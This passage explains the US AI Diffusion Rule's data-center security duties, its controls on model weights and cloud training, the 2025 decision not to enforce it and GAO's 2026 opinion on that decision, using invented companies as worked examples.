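| Avoid ties to the militaries of arms-embargoed countries, and dependence on their advanced chips | Trustworthiness of the operator |
| Refuse certain large training runs | Training |
| Store the weights of the largest closed models only in approved places | The results of training |
| Prevent use by hostile militaries or for repression | Any use of the chips, including training |
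| Keep records for five years and cooperate with inspections | Checking all of the above |

#### Guarding the chips

The security standard was FedRAMP High, the level the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified data in commercial clouds. BIS also required server rooms to have no windows and operators to have either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year.

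The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. Someone who had worked for a private company from one of those countries needed extra vetting. The operator of a data center in Singapore would have had to ask many engineers about previous jobs in China.

During shipping, the operator had to keep a continuous record of who held the chips and report any loss, theft or tampering within 30 days. After installing them, it had to send BIS a count for each facility every February 1 and August 1. The VEU program also required inventory reports by January 15 and July 15, so an operator would have had four reporting dates a year. A universal VEU had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

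BIS wanted applicants for national status to show they could prove that the chips had stayed in the approved country. It suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a secure server nearby. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Network congestion can also delay replies, so a slow one doesn't show that the chip is farther away.

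#### Refusing a training run

A VEU needed permission from BIS to train certain models in a middle-group country. It also needed permission to rent machines for such training to a company based outside the United States and the allied countries, wherever the machines were. These restrictions applied, with some exceptions, to models with closed weights that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The rule separately controlled the export of those models' weights.

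Jatobá, the invented Brazilian AI developer, wants 100,000 H100s to train a large model. If Potomac were a universal VEU, it would have to refuse Jatobá in Brazil, in Germany and apparently even in Virginia, because the guidelines covered the whole company and had no exception for machines in the United States. An American developer could train the same model in Virginia or Germany, but not in Brazil.

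This was much stricter than the January 2024 proposal, which required only a report. It also avoided a problem with legal authority. BIS did not have to claim that renting a computer in Virginia was an export, since Potomac would have accepted the condition in exchange for permission to send chips to Brazil. A provider with no plans to send chips to a middle-group country could refuse the condition and keep serving Jatobá from Virginia, subject to the rule's separate warning about the export of model weights.

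Potomac could not avoid the restriction in Germany by declining VEU status. To buy chips under the exception for allied countries, an owner had to certify that it would not rent them out for such a training run to any company headquartered or located outside the allied group. The seller had to send BIS the certificate once the owner was due to receive 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A purely German cloud company outside the VEU program would have made the same promise.

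The restriction mattered because the limits on chip numbers would not have prevented large training runs by themselves. Fifty thousand H100s, a middle-group country's basic allocation, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% of maximum speed in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 58 days.

This assumes they are all in one cluster. BIS intended the allocations to keep these countries behind the frontier, not below a fixed number of operations.

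#### Knowing the customer

To apply the training restriction, an operator had to establish roughly the same facts about a customer as under the January 2024 proposal, and also where the customer's ultimate parent company was based. BIS required "end user due diligence" and continuing monitoring, but it left the method to the operator and did not repeat the proposal's detailed instructions on identity checks.

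A national VEU, unlike a universal VEU, had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when it applied and a list of current customers twice a year after that. BIS also dropped the 2024 program's requirement to describe what each customer was doing. The Diffusion Rule covered far more of the world than the earlier program but asked operators to report less about their customers, perhaps because BIS had replaced reporting with a direct ban on the training runs that worried it most.

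Providing customer lists might have conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a concern critics had raised about the cloud proposal. BIS let applicants omit the list if a law prohibited them from providing it. The clause on later reports did not repeat this exception, but it said operators should include the information "as appropriate".

#### Remote use by Chinese companies

The guidelines barred operators from letting the military and intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries use the chips, from handing over chips to anyone in those countries, and from supporting censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

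The Diffusion Rule only partly closed the rental gap in the chip controls. An ordinary Chinese company that only wanted to use the chips remotely could not train a model above the threshold, but the guidelines did not generally forbid it to rent machines to train a smaller one. They expressly allowed customers to run finished models, unless the United States restricted the same service from American data centers. They also allowed fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, if it took no more than 25% of the original training operations. Other export rules and the terms of a particular approval might have been stricter.

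### When the duties began

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, and appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it became law before the public had commented. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual comment procedure, which is largely why this rule took effect when the cloud proposal had not.

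Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for comments. BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026 to meet the guidelines on data-center security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting. Some optional parts were available immediately. On January 29, 2025, *New BIS License Types C76* (2025) announced the codes that exporters would enter in the customs system for shipments to a universal or national VEU.

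It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center under the 2024 program or its successor. BIS would have added an approved operator to a public list in the export regulations, though the operator could show exporters its approval letter before BIS updated the list. The October 2024 list includes the Chinese subsidiaries of the chip company AMD and the equipment maker Applied Materials, but those entries belonged to the older program. The new customs codes show that BIS was preparing for shipments, but not that any took place. Applicants had little time, since BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but a company would first have had to document its security, ownership and supply chain.

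### The argument over the design

The Biden administration argued that the rule would spread American AI as well as protect it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for keeping the technology from moving offshore and ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS acknowledged that American companies might need large clusters abroad to serve foreign customers and stay ahead. It also expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American companies would miss. BIS therefore offered approved operators a way around the country allocations instead of simply blocking sales.

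The companies that sold or operated the chips disagreed about how much of the rule to keep. Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it misguided on the day it came out and objected that the Biden administration had drafted it in secret. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, had warned a week earlier that it would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the limits on the number of chips in middle-group countries but supported requirements for secure data centers.

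Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected in January to the limits on some EU members. Their objection was particularly strong because the EU is a single market, so a cloud company can serve Polish customers from Germany. The limit on Poland would have done little to stop those customers from using advanced chips remotely, and would mainly have affected where companies built data centers.

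Microsoft's proposal raises the question of whether BIS could have imposed the security duties without the limits. BIS wrote that the country allocations would encourage operators to seek VEU status. If ordinary licences had been plentiful, few companies would have volunteered for yearly audits, staff vetting and a ban on some customers. But BIS could have attached the same duties to every large licence without limiting the number of chips. That would have kept the oversight and offended friendly countries much less. It would also have let companies build clusters of any size in the middle group of countries, which BIS considered a danger in itself because a government can seize a data center or change sides after the chips arrive.

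The commercial objection depended on whether middle-group countries could buy comparable chips from anyone else. If they could not, most operators would probably have accepted the rule's conditions or built somewhere else. If China could export good AI chips in large numbers, an operator could avoid American oversight by buying them. American chipmakers would then lose the sale, and BIS would lose the information. BIS tried to discourage this by requiring VEUs to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from arms-embargoed countries, but that condition could not bind a company that never applied for VEU status.

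BIS would also have had to check on operators worldwide. It estimated that the rule would generate about 800 additional submissions, and it planned to inspect records and facilities. If an operator broke its promises, BIS could revoke its status, refuse it more chips and seek penalties under the export rules, but it could not easily recover the chips the operator already had. The threat would have been most effective against a company like Potomac, which has property in the United States and needs new chips every year, and weaker against a national VEU that had no American business and had already installed all the chips it wanted.

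## The AI Diffusion Rule's model-weight control and cloud training

A cloud provider that did not want to become a validated end user could keep its chips in the United States and rent them to anyone it liked. Potomac, the invented provider in Virginia, would export nothing by renting a cluster to Jatobá, the invented Brazilian developer, since BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing power was generally not an export. But Jatobá would presumably want to take the finished model home, and the Diffusion Rule made that an export requiring a licence. The rule reached Potomac in four steps:

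1. It put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the list of controlled items, as ECCN 4E091.
2. It required a licence to send those weights to any other country, with an exception for companies based in the United States or an allied country.
3. It warned that a provider whose machines trained the model might be aiding and abetting a violation if the customer exported the weights without a licence.
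4. It made training for certain foreign-headquartered customers a red flag, so the provider had to ask about exports.

### The weights as a controlled item

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies an entry on the government's list of controlled goods, software and technology. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights, meaning all the learned values, of any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control the weights because the rest of a model is of little use without them, and because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Someone who has the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily. BIS did not control the weights of smaller models because they were already stored around the world.

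BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allied countries.

BIS also explained how to count the operations. In its example of a very simple model, each piece of training data takes six operations per parameter: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pieces of data. If the same formula holds for a language model with a trillion parameters, it would reach the threshold after

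10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>,

or about 17 trillion pieces of text, each roughly the length of a short word.

Operations used for fine-tuning also counted, and sometimes so did those used to generate the training data. If more than 10% of a run's operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it. Suppose Jatobá trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a model with unpublished weights that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Jatobá's own run is well below the threshold, but the total is at least 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the weights are controlled. Potomac would have to ask Jatobá about the other model, because it could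 not work out the total from its billing records or chip activity.

### Which customers, and what to ask

The new warning, number 28 in BIS's list of red flags, applied when a company provided IaaS or other computing services to help train a 4E091 model for an entity that was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allied countries, or whose ultimate parent was. It therefore covered training for Jatobá and for developers from China, Poland or Portugal. Training for a Delaware subsidiary of one of these companies was also covered, because its parent was headquartered outside the listed countries.

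BIS described the red flag more narrowly in its commentary than in the regulation, as a warning to providers in the United States that train a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarized it that way, while Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) followed the broader wording. BIS probably emphasized subsidiaries because they are the easiest case to miss. A subsidiary that receives its weights in Virginia has not exported anything yet, and the provider may never notice when the subsidiary forwards them to its foreign parent. A careful provider would still have followed the broader wording, because it is in the regulation itself.

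The provider had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to get one before exporting. The provider did not have to verify the answer with documents, notify BIS or delay the training. BIS encouraged providers with domestic customers to find out where the weights would go.

Training the model did not require a licence, so a provider that finished the run without one had not yet broken this rule. If the weights then left the country without a licence, the customer would be liable as the exporter. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) also forbids anyone to aid or abet an illegal export. A provider that had asked whether the customer planned to export the weights, and had received a believable "no", would have a good defence. One that had never asked, or had gone ahead knowing that the customer would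 export without a licence, would find it hard to deny knowledge of the violation.

The maximum penalties under ECRA are much the same as those in the cloud proposal, except that the basic civil penalty, before adjustment for inflation, is $300,000 instead of $250,000. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which might be the worst penalty for a provider that equips data centers abroad.

### Published weights and a moving threshold

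The control did not apply to published weights. The export rules treat information as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. Weights that anyone can download and share would qualify, but weights offered only to approved researchers might not.

BIS said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". Its examples of benefits included safety research by small groups and translation software from small companies.

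A developer could also build on a published model without bringing the result under the control, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. The regulation set this limit at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of a benchmark number of operations, whichever was higher. BIS's commentary gave the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a developer planning to add an amount between the two might not have known which figure applied.

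The threshold for closed models could rise as well. BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if a company in any country, including China, published a model that would take at least 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need an export licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one was freely available. It also specified that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improved.

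This avoided the usual problem with fixed thresholds but made the threshold much harder to apply. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* suggested that exporters might struggle to compare a closed model with an open one. They could rely on any guidance issued by BIS, or on any technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Otherwise, they could ask BIS to classify the model. Cloud providers faced the same problem earlier, because the red flag depended on whether a model that did not yet exist would be covered.

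### Weights trained outside the United States

The 2024 cloud proposal did not cover training at the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, such as Potomac's in Frankfurt. BIS closed this gap for model weights with a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

The new foreign direct product rule covered 4E091 weights produced outside the United States by a "complete plant" or a "major component" of one, if that equipment was a controlled AI chip or computer. In effect, BIS treated the data center as a factory and the weights as its product. If Jatobá trained its model on H100s in Frankfurt, it would need a licence to send the weights to Brazil. The rule would still cover the weights after further training on uncontrolled chips.

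If Jatobá trained the model in its own data center in Brazil, the weights would be subject to American law even though no American company had taken part in the training. Jatobá could apparently keep using them where they were, but would need a licence to send them to Argentina or hand them to another company in Brazil. BIS justified this on the grounds that such a model could not be trained without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

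### Three customers

A developer headquartered in Shanghai sets up a Delaware subsidiary, which rents 100,000 H100s in Virginia from Potomac, a hypothetical cloud provider, to train a closed model above the threshold. The chip controls require no export licence because the chips stay in the United States. The red flag applies because the parent company is Chinese, so Potomac has to ask whether the subsidiary plans to export the model's weights. Sending them to Shanghai would require a licence that BIS would normally refuse. Potomac could not safely continue if it knew that the subsidiary would send them without one.

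If the subsidiary says the weights will stay in Virginia, Potomac can go ahead unless it has reason to doubt this. Users in Shanghai can then send questions to the model over the internet and receive its answers, because the Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on such access. The Chinese parent would have the use of a powerful model, although the United States could still cut off its access, which it could not do if the parent had a copy in Shanghai.

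However, the subsidiary might need export licences for some of its staff. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States generally counts as an export to that person's country. AGORA's copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that BIS waived the new licence requirement for regular permanent employees of companies based in the United States or allied countries, but this would not cover employees of a Chinese-owned company. An engineer who was a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence might therefore need a licence to work with the weights in Virginia. The developer would have trouble training the model if its own engineers could not open it.

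A developer based in Berlin, with no foreign parent company, rents the same machines. The red flag does not apply, and the license exception lets the developer take the weights to its data center in Germany, or even to one in Brazil, if the storage meets BIS's security standards. Neither Potomac nor the developer has to notify BIS.

The security standards were demanding all the same. The developer had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organization's data and limit how fast any connection could send data out. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow set of approved functions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. Six months hold about 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the stricter condition would apply from about

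2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 125,000 bytes a second,

which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

If an Abu Dhabi company bought the German developer, the red flag would apply to the developer's next training run. According to BIS's commentary, the developer would also lose the licence exception.

The company Jatobá trains a model in Virginia and promises to put the weights online for anyone to download. Once it does, the weights are no longer controlled, and people in Brazil or China can download them legally.

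After the training run ends, Jatobá may want to spend a month testing the weights in Brazil before publishing them. A literal reading would require a licence for that transfer. BIS presumably did not want to obstruct open releases, because its guidelines for validated end users said they did not prevent "intentional publication" of weights. But that statement applied only to the guidelines, and the red flag had no matching exception. Jatobá's safest course would be to test the model in Virginia and publish it from there.

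Potomac would also have to rely on Jatobá's promise to publish the weights, because the exception depends on what the customer does after training. A developer could say that it planned to publish, download the weights and then change its mind.

### Stopping a run without hearing about the others

The weight control and the proposed training report dealt with many of the same customers, but they gave the government different things.

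| | Training report (proposed January 2024) | Weight control and red flag (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | IEEPA | ECRA |
| Customers | Any foreign person | Companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, outside the United States and the 18 allied countries |
| Models | Technical conditions not yet set | Closed models, from 10<sup>26</sup> operations at first |
| Provider's duty | Report to BIS within 15 days | Ask whether the customer will export the model |
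| What BIS would learn | Every covered run | Only what appeared in licence and classification requests |
| Power to intervene | None | Refuse a licence to export the weights |

BIS could block only the export of a model's weights. But few customers would pay $288 million to train a model they could not export, so refusing the licence would often prevent the training run as well.

Under the control, BIS would have learned much less than under the proposed training report. It would have heard nothing about the German developer, or about the Chinese one if the weights stayed in Virginia and no employee needed a licence. It might have learned of Jatobá's open model only on its public release. The report would have covered all three, at least if the Chinese parent's involvement made the Delaware subsidiary's run a foreign transaction. The report would have been more useful for finding out how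 much foreign training took place on American machines, and the control for keeping certain models out of China.

If BIS had received no licence applications, the reason would also have been unclear. Customers might have been keeping their weights in the United States, training elsewhere, or exporting weights illegally.

### Legal doubts

The main doubt is whether BIS was restricting a service while claiming to restrict an export. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review argued that BIS had in effect restricted cloud providers by presuming that certain services would lead to an illegal export. BIS can restrict services by Americans only in listed areas, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. If BIS could not forbid Potomac to rent out its machines, it arguably should not be able to block the rental by presuming that it would lead to an illegal export.

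BIS had a fairly good answer. Weights are information, and copying them to Brazil sends them across a border, which using a computer in Virginia does not do. BIS also kept to the approach of the 2009 advice, which had treated the customer, not the provider, as the exporter of any results. And the provider could ask the customer and go ahead despite the presumption if the answer was credible. This defense works well for a customer that plans to download its model, but it is weaker for one that intends to leave the weights in Virginia, because BIS presumed a "substantial risk" of export based only on where the customer was headquartered.

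A cloud provider could also contest an aiding-and-abetting claim by citing *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering terrorists a service open to everyone. The case concerned a different law, but the provider could similarly argue that it sells ordinary computing and takes no part in what customers do with the results. That argument would be strong for a small web host but less convincing from Potomac, because it would have negotiated a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars and BIS would have told it exactly what to ask.

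BIS weakened its case by writing in its commentary that the cloud provider performs the training run and then transfers the weights to the customer. With IaaS, the customer usually runs the training and copies the files itself. The aiding theory can hold despite this mistake, because someone can help with an export without ever holding the goods. But the suggestion that the provider apply for the licence looks odd, since the provider may know very little about the model.

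BIS announced shortly before companies had to comply that it would not enforce the rule, so no provider had to test these arguments in court. The text stayed in the regulations for more than a year afterwards. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations, still showed restrictions on training 4E091 models.

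## The 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did so in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which could not repeal the regulation. The rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, and was still law a year later.

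### The announcement and its reasons

BIS justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". These countries were the rule's middle group, which lawyers at Jenner & Block and elsewhere call Tier 2. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS also promised to issue a regulation formalizing the rescission, and a replacement rule at some later date.

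The diplomatic reason had the most support, since two European commissioners had objected publicly in January. BIS did not estimate the harm to innovation. It also did not discuss the control on model weights or the security duties for data centers, both of which it could have kept while dropping the limits on countries.

BIS issued the release in two versions. The department "initiated" a rescission in a PDF dated May 12 and "announced" one on the web page of May 13. The law firm Akin Gump used "initiated" in its summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and added on May 16 that BIS had published an updated release. The difference mattered later, when the Commerce Department had to defend the announcement and relied on having only begun a rescission.

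Nvidia and Oracle had opposed the rule, and Microsoft had asked for a looser version. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued in April 2025 for keeping the rule and tightening parts of it, for instance by lowering the number of chips that a buyer in the middle group could get without a licence. The outcome was closest to what Nvidia and Oracle had asked for, but their lobbying may not have caused it, because the administration had its own reasons to reject one of Biden's last major rules.

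The timing also suited the president's foreign policy. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that several news outlets had predicted the rescission would coincide with Trump's trip to the Middle East that week, during which American executives were seeking AI investments. On May 13, in Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as the first phase of a larger project. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

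These sales still needed a licence, as exports of advanced chips to both countries had before the Diffusion Rule, but the rule's limit on each country's total no longer applied. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 has more than twice the total processing performance of an H100, so either purchase would have exceeded the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule allocated to a middle-group country for three years. Under the rule, the companies would probably have had to become validated end users or wait for their governments to reach an arrangement with the United States.

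The department made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. The Trump administration thus kept the Diffusion Rule's basic bargain, in which an operator accepts oversight in exchange for chips, but negotiated it with individual companies instead of writing it into general rules.

### A licence for some AI training

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day. In one, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. In another, it listed signs that a buyer might divert American chips to China. The third, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, is the most relevant to cloud providers.

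In the policy statement, BIS (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training AI could enable military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China) or Macau. It also described three activities that might require a licence. The examples in the table use Potomac, the invented cloud provider in Virginia, and Straits, the invented reseller in Singapore. Straits now also owns some chips.

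| Activity | Who may need the licence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider | The seller | A server maker sells H100s to Straits for a Shanghai developer's training run |
| Changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has | The provider | Straits turns over an existing cluster to the Shanghai developer |
| Giving support, or performing a contract or service, as a US person | The US person | Potomac rents the developer a cluster in Virginia |

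Under the statement, a company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" both that the training is for, or on behalf of, a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If a Shanghai retailer rents machines from Potomac to train a shopping assistant, only the first condition applies. If Potomac learns that the retailer is really building the model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, it needs a licence before continuing.

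The statement is easy to misread because BIS put the condition about weapons and intelligence in an introductory sentence and left it out of the three descriptions that follow. Someone who read only the description for US persons would conclude that any help with training a Chinese company's model might need a licence. The press release encouraged this broader reading by describing the guidance as a warning about training and running "Chinese AI models" in general, although the statement covers only training.

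BIS said the statement updated its earlier advisory opinions. Its 2009 opinion on renting out computing power had already made an exception for US persons' services to certain weapons programs. Under the third activity, the same kind of restriction applies to AI training. The law firm Crowell & Moring traces the licence requirements to existing prohibitions on US persons and on military-intelligence uses. BIS therefore did not have to claim that Potomac exports anything when a customer in Shanghai logs in to a computer in Virginia.

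The second activity goes further because the export rules follow controlled American chips after they leave the United States. A change of end use or end user within a foreign country can count as a transfer that needs a licence. By applying this rule to chips a provider already has, BIS could reach Straits even if no American had any part in the rental. But it is unclear what Straits transfers, since the chips stay in the same building under the same owner. In 2009, BIS had relied on the fact that a provider of computing power does not ship the customer anything, and it did not explain how the two positions are consistent.

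The statement set no computing threshold. This makes some sense, because a fairly small model trained on biological or military data might be more useful to a weapons program than a large chatbot. BIS had replaced a crude test based on the size of a training run with a more relevant one based on the model's eventual purpose. But providers would often be unable to apply the new test, because they can estimate the size of a training run from their billing records but not what the model will be used for.

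### What a provider had to know

BIS applied the export rules' broad definition of knowledge, which its 2024 cloud proposal also used, and warned companies not to "self-blind". Potomac therefore could not avoid the licence requirement by telling its sales staff never to ask Chinese customers about their work. But it did not have to read every customer's files, and a customer could hide a military connection well enough that Potomac had no knowledge of it.

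The companion guidance on diversion made it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. According to WilmerHale, BIS's warning signs included a buyer that had never received advanced chips before 2022, a buyer with only a residential address, and a data-center operator that could not confirm it had the infrastructure to run the chips. Another was a buyer that provides IaaS but does not or cannot affirm that its own customers are headquartered outside China.

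A seller of servers would therefore ask Straits where its customers are based, and Straits could answer only if it had asked them. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 relied on a similar chain of questions, but it gave detailed instructions on what information to collect and how long to keep it. In 2025, BIS left those decisions to the companies.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes further recommended checks, including a closer review of any data center that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly

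10,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 7,100 H100s.

At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would take more than a year to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order. The recommended review therefore applied even to data centers much smaller than those Biden had wanted providers to report on.

The BIS documents were not binding in the way a regulation is, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concludes that they set new standards for knowledge and due diligence. WilmerHale argues that they also give exporters knowledge that can itself trigger a licence requirement. That seems too strong if it means that a company knows what a particular customer is doing because it has read a general warning. But a company that sees one of BIS's published warning signs in a transaction and proceeds anyway can hardly claim that it missed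 the significance. According to WilmerHale, a senior BIS official also said that the agency planned larger penalties where such signs were present or a company had failed to investigate.

In the statement, BIS also warned that it might add foreign parties to its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending them items covered by the US export rules. It could list parties that trained models for Chinese customers, even where no violation occurred, if the models "could support" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is a lower standard than the one for requiring a licence for the training itself, under which the company must know that the model will be used in this way.

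For a provider like Straits, which needs new chips every year, a listing might be worse than a fine, and BIS would not have to collect money from a company in Singapore. The threat also gives providers a reason to refuse Chinese customers altogether. Straits cannot be sure how BIS will judge a model's potential, so it might reasonably decide not to risk its supply of chips for a single training contract. A provider that needed no more American chips would have much less to fear.

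BIS kept a narrow version of one of the three duties the government had tried to place on cloud providers, the duty to refuse customers. A provider with the necessary knowledge had to turn the customer away or wait for a licence. BIS did not directly require providers to identify their customers, but doing so helped protect them from accusations of ignoring warning signs. BIS did not revive the duty to report. It would learn about a training run if a company applied for a licence or disclosed a violation, but a provider that had checked a Chinese customer and found nothing wrong had no reason to tell anyone.

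### Whether a press release can be a rule

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release was itself a rule. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and gives opinions on such questions.

Her question arose under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule under special procedures. If it does, the rule has no force, and the agency cannot issue another in substantially the same form. BIS had not sent Congress the press release.

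GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. It found that the planned rescission was not yet open to review, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the regulation. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, because an agency had issued it, it applied to every company that the Diffusion Rule covered, and it set policy for the future.

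The Commerce Department had argued that the release was only a first step and so not a final action. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 appeals court case on when a company can challenge an agency in court. GAO replied that the case concerned lawsuits and did not limit Congress's oversight. GAO also pointed out that the order to enforcement staff was not a draft. The department had not asked for comments on it or identified a later step at which it might reconsider.

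The department's other argument was harder to answer. Agencies always have to choose which violations to pursue, and the Act exempts rules of internal procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce compared its policy to a 2018 Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, which GAO had found exempt. GAO explained that immigration law imposed the same duties before and after that memorandum. It drew the same distinction for a one-year grace period on student loans, during which borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing.

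GAO thought the press release was closer to the National Credit Union Administration's decision to stop requiring certain credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees. BIS had likewise stopped requiring companies to get licences, file reports and ask questions about model weights. The department also weakened its argument that the policy was an internal procedure by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

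Commerce could object that companies' legal duties were unchanged, just as the student borrowers' were, because GAO accepted that the Diffusion Rule was still law. GAO answered that the duties "no longer function in practice", which is convincing mainly because the policy covered everyone and had no end date. Commerce would have had a much better argument if BIS had announced that it would pursue the most serious violations first, or had delayed enforcement for a few months.

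GAO's decision meant that the non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule still applied and that no legally valid action had excused companies from complying with it. Little changed in practice, however. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

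Later that month, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record under the title *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*. The printing mattered because, when an agency has not submitted a rule, the Senate usually treats the printing of GAO's opinion as the start of the period in which Congress can disapprove the rule. No disapproval resolution seems to have followed. To succeed, it would have needed either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

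The decision left companies with a risk that is hard to measure. The government has five years to seek penalties for a violation of the export rules. If Potomac shipped 60,000 H100s to Brazil in June 2025 without a licence, it could in theory face a case until June 2030, well into the next presidency. Pillsbury thinks companies could argue in their defence that they relied on the agency's public promise. Potomac's customers and suppliers might also worry, because General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use, service or finance an item they know was exported illegally. Pillsbury therefore advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

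### Chinese companies outside China

The press release also caused confusion about an older rule. Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself was elsewhere. This prevented a Shanghai company from avoiding the licence requirement by ordering chips through its subsidiary in Malaysia.

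In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the more powerful class of chips, to another section of the regulations and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That announcement apparently covered the only provision that still required a licence to export these chips to the Malaysian subsidiary.

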